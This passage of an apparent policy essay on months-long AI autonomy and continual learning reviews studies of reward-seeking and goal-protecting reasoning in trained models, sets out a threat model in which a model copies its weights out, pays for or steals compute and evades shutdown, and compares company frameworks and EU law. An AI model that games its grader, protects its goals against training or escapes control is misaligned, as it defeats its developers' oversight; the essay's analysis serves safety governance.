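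The evidence so far partly supports Shah's argument. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue its score, as Shah's argument implies. But the result comes from a single run, and a model that pleases its grader today could still have a more distant aim.

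*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, explains mathematically why traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If this is right, the variety of tasks may matter as well as their length, and a developer could encourage reward-seeking without using any month-long tasks.

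Apollo Research's report on the model GLM-5.3 (October 2026) is harder to reconcile with Shah's argument. Apollo, a safety laboratory, found that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would shape future models, a concern that extends well beyond the end of a task. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could protect bad goals, because a model could behave well in training to keep its goals from being changed. However, occasional remarks in a model's reasoning fall far short of a stable goal that guides its behaviour for months.

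The three studies suggest that current training produces reward-seeking more often than long-range ambition. None tested a model trained on tasks that last months, which is the case that matters most here.

### What independent operation would require

A model with a harmful long-range goal would be hardest to stop if it ran outside its developer's control. Anthropic describes a scenario in which a model copies its weights to an outside server, sets up a scaffold there, and pays for or steals computing power. The copy would have to keep obtaining computing power while avoiding detection, so a single successful break-in would not be enough.

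Computing costs would be hard to cover. Suppose a server that can run a frontier model costs $20 an hour. Running a single copy for 30 days would then cost $14,400. The leader on Vending-Bench 2 in November ended its simulated year with $16,484, which would pay for about five weeks. Agents have done worse in trials with real money. However, these results don't measure income from crime, and a model might be much better at breaking into computers than at running a shop.

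The copy would also have to survive attempts to shut it down. If each copy had a 20% chance of being shut down in any month, it would have about a 7% chance of lasting a year. The copies could keep their number steady by starting one new copy each month for every four that survived, but each new copy would add to the cost and give investigators another chance to find the operation.

Over several months, the copies would have to adapt as companies closed accounts, fixed security flaws and learned to recognise their methods. Continual learning would be especially useful because copies with a shared memory could all use what one of them discovered. In February, Anthropic thought independent replication and adaptation would require more long-term planning than Opus 4.6 had shown, especially if the copies did not share a detailed plan.

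The available tests cover parts of this process better than the whole. Agents have broken into outside systems, as in the Hugging Face incident. Redwood Research thinks models are beginning to show signs that they could start lasting, unauthorised copies inside a company, where they would not need to earn money or move their weights. There is much less evidence that a model could support itself outside the company for months. A safe test would have to restrict the model's access to money and the internet, which would remove much of what makes independent operation difficult.

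Researchers also disagree about how much harm an escaped model could do. In February and April, Anthropic rated the limited stakes of an escape as a moderate protection. It thought an escaped copy would have less potential for irreversible harm than a model that sabotaged research inside the company, and that catching an attempt would give staff a valuable warning. Mowshowitz rejects similar reasoning in the August report and sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would do little damage. Anthropic's position is easier to defend for a copy with frozen weights and poor memory, which newer models and better defences would soon overtake. A copy that kept learning might not fall behind this way.

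## Thresholds in company frameworks and in law

A model's ability to work alone for months affects how risky Anthropic considers it, but that ability would not by itself trigger any duty under the company's policy. OpenAI's framework comes closer to such a rule because it has a category for the ability, called Long-range Autonomy, but it sets no level at which the company must act.

### OpenAI's Long-range Autonomy category

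OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous abilities into tracked categories and research categories. OpenAI tests major new models for the tracked abilities, each of which has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For the research categories, OpenAI commits only to studying the danger, developing tests and sharing its findings where feasible.

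OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Measurable: tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm on that path would reach the level in OpenAI's definition.
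- Net new: nobody could have caused the harm on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the process has begun.

Three of OpenAI's categories qualified in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Long-range Autonomy did not qualify. OpenAI defines it as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack.

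An earlier version of the framework had a single category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI split it into self-improvement, which it now tracks, and two research categories, Long-range Autonomy and autonomous replication. It said the threat models for the two research categories were not yet mature enough to track. It did not say which of the five criteria Long-range Autonomy fails, but measurability is a likely candidate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as areas with mature evaluations, and METR still struggles to measure tasks longer than 16 hours. The definition of Long-range Autonomy also relies on harms that other categories cover, such as cyberattacks, which are dangerous mainly for reasons other than their length.

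If a model has Long-range Autonomy and is also rated High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI suggests it might require a report on safeguards against misalignment. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, already meets the second condition. Its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, rates it Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two tracked categories. However, there is no agreed test for Long-range Autonomy.

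OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that could support an argument that a misaligned model is safe. OpenAI can therefore rely on that claim without having said how much autonomous capability would be too much. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published when the framework came out, ailabwatch called it better than the old version but underspecified, especially on misalignment.

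### Where OpenAI's framework stands in late 2026

OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached that level. The company's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The threshold led OpenAI to pause development work soon after the test results, without proof that the model had crossed it. But OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were sufficient to continue.

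OpenAI said on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a rewrite already in progress. The November system card still used the three tracked categories from 2025, so the rewrite had apparently not changed them by then.

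OpenAI also has a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presented in May as an application of the older framework to specific regulations (OpenAI, 2026). It sets out three tiers for loss of control. A model in the top tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, can evade monitoring, and can "operate autonomously for extended, sustained periods of time".

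This wording comes close to describing goal pursuit over months, but it does not specify a duration. The tier also requires superhuman skill and stealth along with persistence, so an agent of ordinary ability that worked steadily for a year would not qualify. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold that explicitly mentions autonomy. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Anthropic gives no number for "moderate". When systems reach the threshold, the policy calls for a strong argument that they will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

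A separate threshold covers automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. For example, if more computing and better algorithms together normally increase "effective scale" ninefold each year, doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain.

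In an updated securities filing in November, Anthropic said it might soon reach this threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the statement concerned future models and that Anthropic identified no current model as having exceeded the threshold. The company was also considering a change to its policy to preserve human control over model development.

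Anthropic's 2023 policy made autonomous replication and adaptation a threshold for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and preparation, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify the stricter standard. According to Anthropic (2026), the benchmark for autonomy under the earlier policy was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is within that range, at 5 hours 20 minutes. The current policy has no autonomy checkpoint.

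The consequences of reaching a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, it has presented its most demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the new policy's fundamental design principle is flexibility. A flexible policy can adapt to unforeseen abilities, but it gives outsiders less reason to expect any particular response.

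Google DeepMind bases its autonomy thresholds on instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which intermediate steps, such as avoiding oversight, would serve a goal. A model reaches the lower of the two levels when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without added protections, the company cannot rule out serious interference with human control. At the higher level, automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning is no longer sufficient. Google DeepMind (2025) expanded its framework in September to address models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The framework has separate levels for accelerating and automating AI research.

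| Framework | Autonomy | AI research | Goal pursuit over months | Learning after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Research category | High and Critical thresholds | No threshold | No threshold |
| OpenAI, Governance | Part of the loss-of-control tiers | Part of the loss-of-control tiers | "Extended, sustained periods" | No threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Moderate capacity", with access and subterfuge | Full replacement or doubled progress | No threshold | No threshold |
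| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Through instrumental reasoning | Acceleration and automation levels | No threshold | No threshold |

One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. But the acceleration could come from many short runs, so no single run would have to last for months.

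### Autonomy and learning in EU law

The European Union's AI Act refers to learning after release in its definition of an AI system. Under Article 3, such a system operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12 explains adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". Because of the word "may", a system with frozen weights also counts, and the definition adds no duties for systems that do adapt.

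The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks" and "its level of autonomy and scalability". The annex sets no score for either criterion, so neither triggers designation automatically.

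The most specific provisions on continual learning apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15 requires developers of systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service" to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". For example, a hiring tool might learn only from the careers of people it recommended, and so get no evidence that it had wrongly rejected others.

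Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and described in the technical documentation. A provider can therefore have some of a system's later learning assessed in advance.

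US regulation of medical software offers a precedent. Since 2022, federal law has explicitly allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. The company can then make those changes without a new application. This approach suits software that reads one kind of scan, because its accuracy has a clear measure. Such a plan would be much harder to write for an agent that might learn accounting from one user and network security from another.

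The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to naming both long-horizon goal pursuit and continual learning. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its list of capabilities that may create systemic risk includes "capabilities to operate autonomously", "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks" and "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". Signatories take this list into account when they identify risks, but they choose their own risk tiers, as OpenAI did for loss of control.

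### A smaller model that improves for six months

Consider a hypothetical assistant with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24}.$$

Suppose a model's training compute is below the EU threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations and well below the $10^{26}$ threshold in SB 53, California's law on frontier models. After release, each user's copy changes its own weights as it works. Over six months, some copies become much better at finding flaws in software.

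The extra training would hardly affect the total. At 25,000 tokens an hour, a copy reads about 25 million tokens in six working months. Training on them once takes

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 2.5 \times 10^{7} = 1.5 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. The combined learning of about 270,000 copies would be needed to reach the EU limit, even if it all counted towards one model. Whether it counts at all is unclear. Recital 111 refers to computation for improving a model "prior to deployment", while the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's life. Neither clearly deals with copies that train themselves.

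Suppose the assistant's developer also followed one of the company frameworks. These would be its main duties:

| Rule | Does it apply at release? | When is a reassessment due? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | The developer must keep its documentation up to date, but owes no new test of dangerous abilities |
| AI Act, systemic risk | No | If the model passes the limit, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks; the Commission may designate the model sooner |
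| AI Act, high-risk uses | Only for uses such as screening job applicants | After a substantial modification outside the approved plan |
| California's SB 53 | No | None is due while training stays below the limit |
| OpenAI's framework | If the model might plausibly reach a threshold | After a significant change in how people use it, or an unexpectedly large gain in ability |
| Anthropic's policy | Yes, if the model is public | In a risk report every three to six months |

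Under the AI Act, then, the assistant could acquire a dangerous skill without triggering a requirement for a new safety test. The Commission could designate it, but only if somebody noticed the change. OpenAI's framework also depends on someone noticing, because it assumes that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. That assumption is reasonable for small updates made by engineers, but less so for thousands of copies that learn unsupervised. Anthropic's policy handles this example best because its reports are due on a schedule, although a single report on the model could still miss the few copies that had changed most.

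If the Commission designated the assistant, and its developer had signed the code of practice, a schedule for reviewing the developer's report on the model would apply. OpenAI says it must update its report on a model if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is necessary. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, but the developer of a learning system would have to test it to know that.

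The legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025) foresaw much of this problem in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*. If models improve in use, limits on training computation become a poorer guide to ability, and audits done before release go out of date. There could eventually be at least as many models as users. Regulating companies instead of models would not fully solve the problem, because important changes would happen after the company had finished its work.

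Liability also becomes harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software firm adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate again. The agent who caused the change probably could not have detected it, and the developer, which had the expertise to prevent it, no longer controlled the model. Wilf-Townsend, whose analysis is openly speculative, expects pressure for continuous monitoring of individual copies, which could threaten users' privacy, or for limits on how developers allow models to change.

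### Separate thresholds or thresholds on harmful outcomes

Regulators and companies could set thresholds directly for months-long goal pursuit and continual learning, or only for harmful outcomes, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon.

The best reason for separate thresholds is that these two abilities weaken the argument that a model is too limited to cross any of the others. With a separate threshold, the developer would know when, for example, a model's failure at a two-day cyberattack no longer rules out success at a two-month one. The threshold could also provide warning of harms that nobody has foreseen. OpenAI has no threshold for persistence, even though a mistake about instructions led to a public leak because its paused model was persistent.

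On the other hand, long-horizon goal pursuit and continual learning are useful and usually harmless. An agent that kept a shop's accounts for a year and gradually learned its suppliers' habits might cross both thresholds without endangering anyone. The same thresholds would miss a model that gave a novice a workable weapon design in ten minutes. Outcome thresholds also cover autonomy where it is most dangerous. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal".

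The companies' experience is also evidence against having a separate threshold for autonomy. Anthropic set one and withdrew it a year later, and OpenAI moved most of its autonomy category into research. But outcome thresholds have also been hard to apply. In February, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It revised the definition in April and again in July, acknowledging that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

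A sensible compromise would use separate thresholds for long-horizon work and continual learning to change what evidence a developer needs, and outcome thresholds to determine when it must stop. Once an agent could work for a month, its developer could no longer cite a lack of autonomy and would have to show that its safeguards hold for that long. Once a system could learn in use, its developer would have to set a date for retesting it. This resembles Anthropic's old checkpoint. The compromise would add some cost for the shop's bookkeeper but would not keep it off the market.

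### What a measurable trigger would have to specify

"Can work autonomously for months" is too vague to serve as a trigger. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimates of the model's 50% time horizon fell on both sides of 40 hours, depending on how it treated cheating, and the interval around the lowest estimate reached exactly 40 hours. Even a rule with a 40-hour threshold would therefore have to specify how to treat cheating and whether to act on the estimate or on its upper limit.

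It would also have to identify the system under test, including its scaffold, tools, computing budget and memory contents. It would need to define what counts as human help and specify whether the agent must keep to its restrictions as well as finish the work. It would also have to state what the developer must do next, by when, and who checks.

A developer could set a threshold at the point where an agent can, without human help and without breaking a stated rule, complete half of all projects that take a skilled person a working month. If the developer tested an agent on 20 such projects and needed 95% confidence to rule out the threshold, it could do so only if the agent completed at most five. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would complete five or fewer about 2% of the time and six or fewer about 6% of the time. Having one expert do each project for comparison would take 3,340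 hours. A 50% success rate may also be too lenient a threshold, since a harmful plan might need to work only once.

For continual learning, part of the trigger is simple, because a developer knows whether it has allowed a system to change its own weights or keep a memory. The harder part is deciding how soon to retest. If a system scores $s$ on a test of a dangerous ability, the threshold is $c$, and the fastest-learning copy gains $r$ points a month, the next test must come within

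$$T = \frac{c-s}{r}$$

months. With a score of 40, a threshold of 60 and a gain of 5 points a month, the developer has four months. A check every six months would come two months too late. The developer would have to estimate $r$ from simulated use before release and leave a margin for copies that learn faster than any in the simulation.
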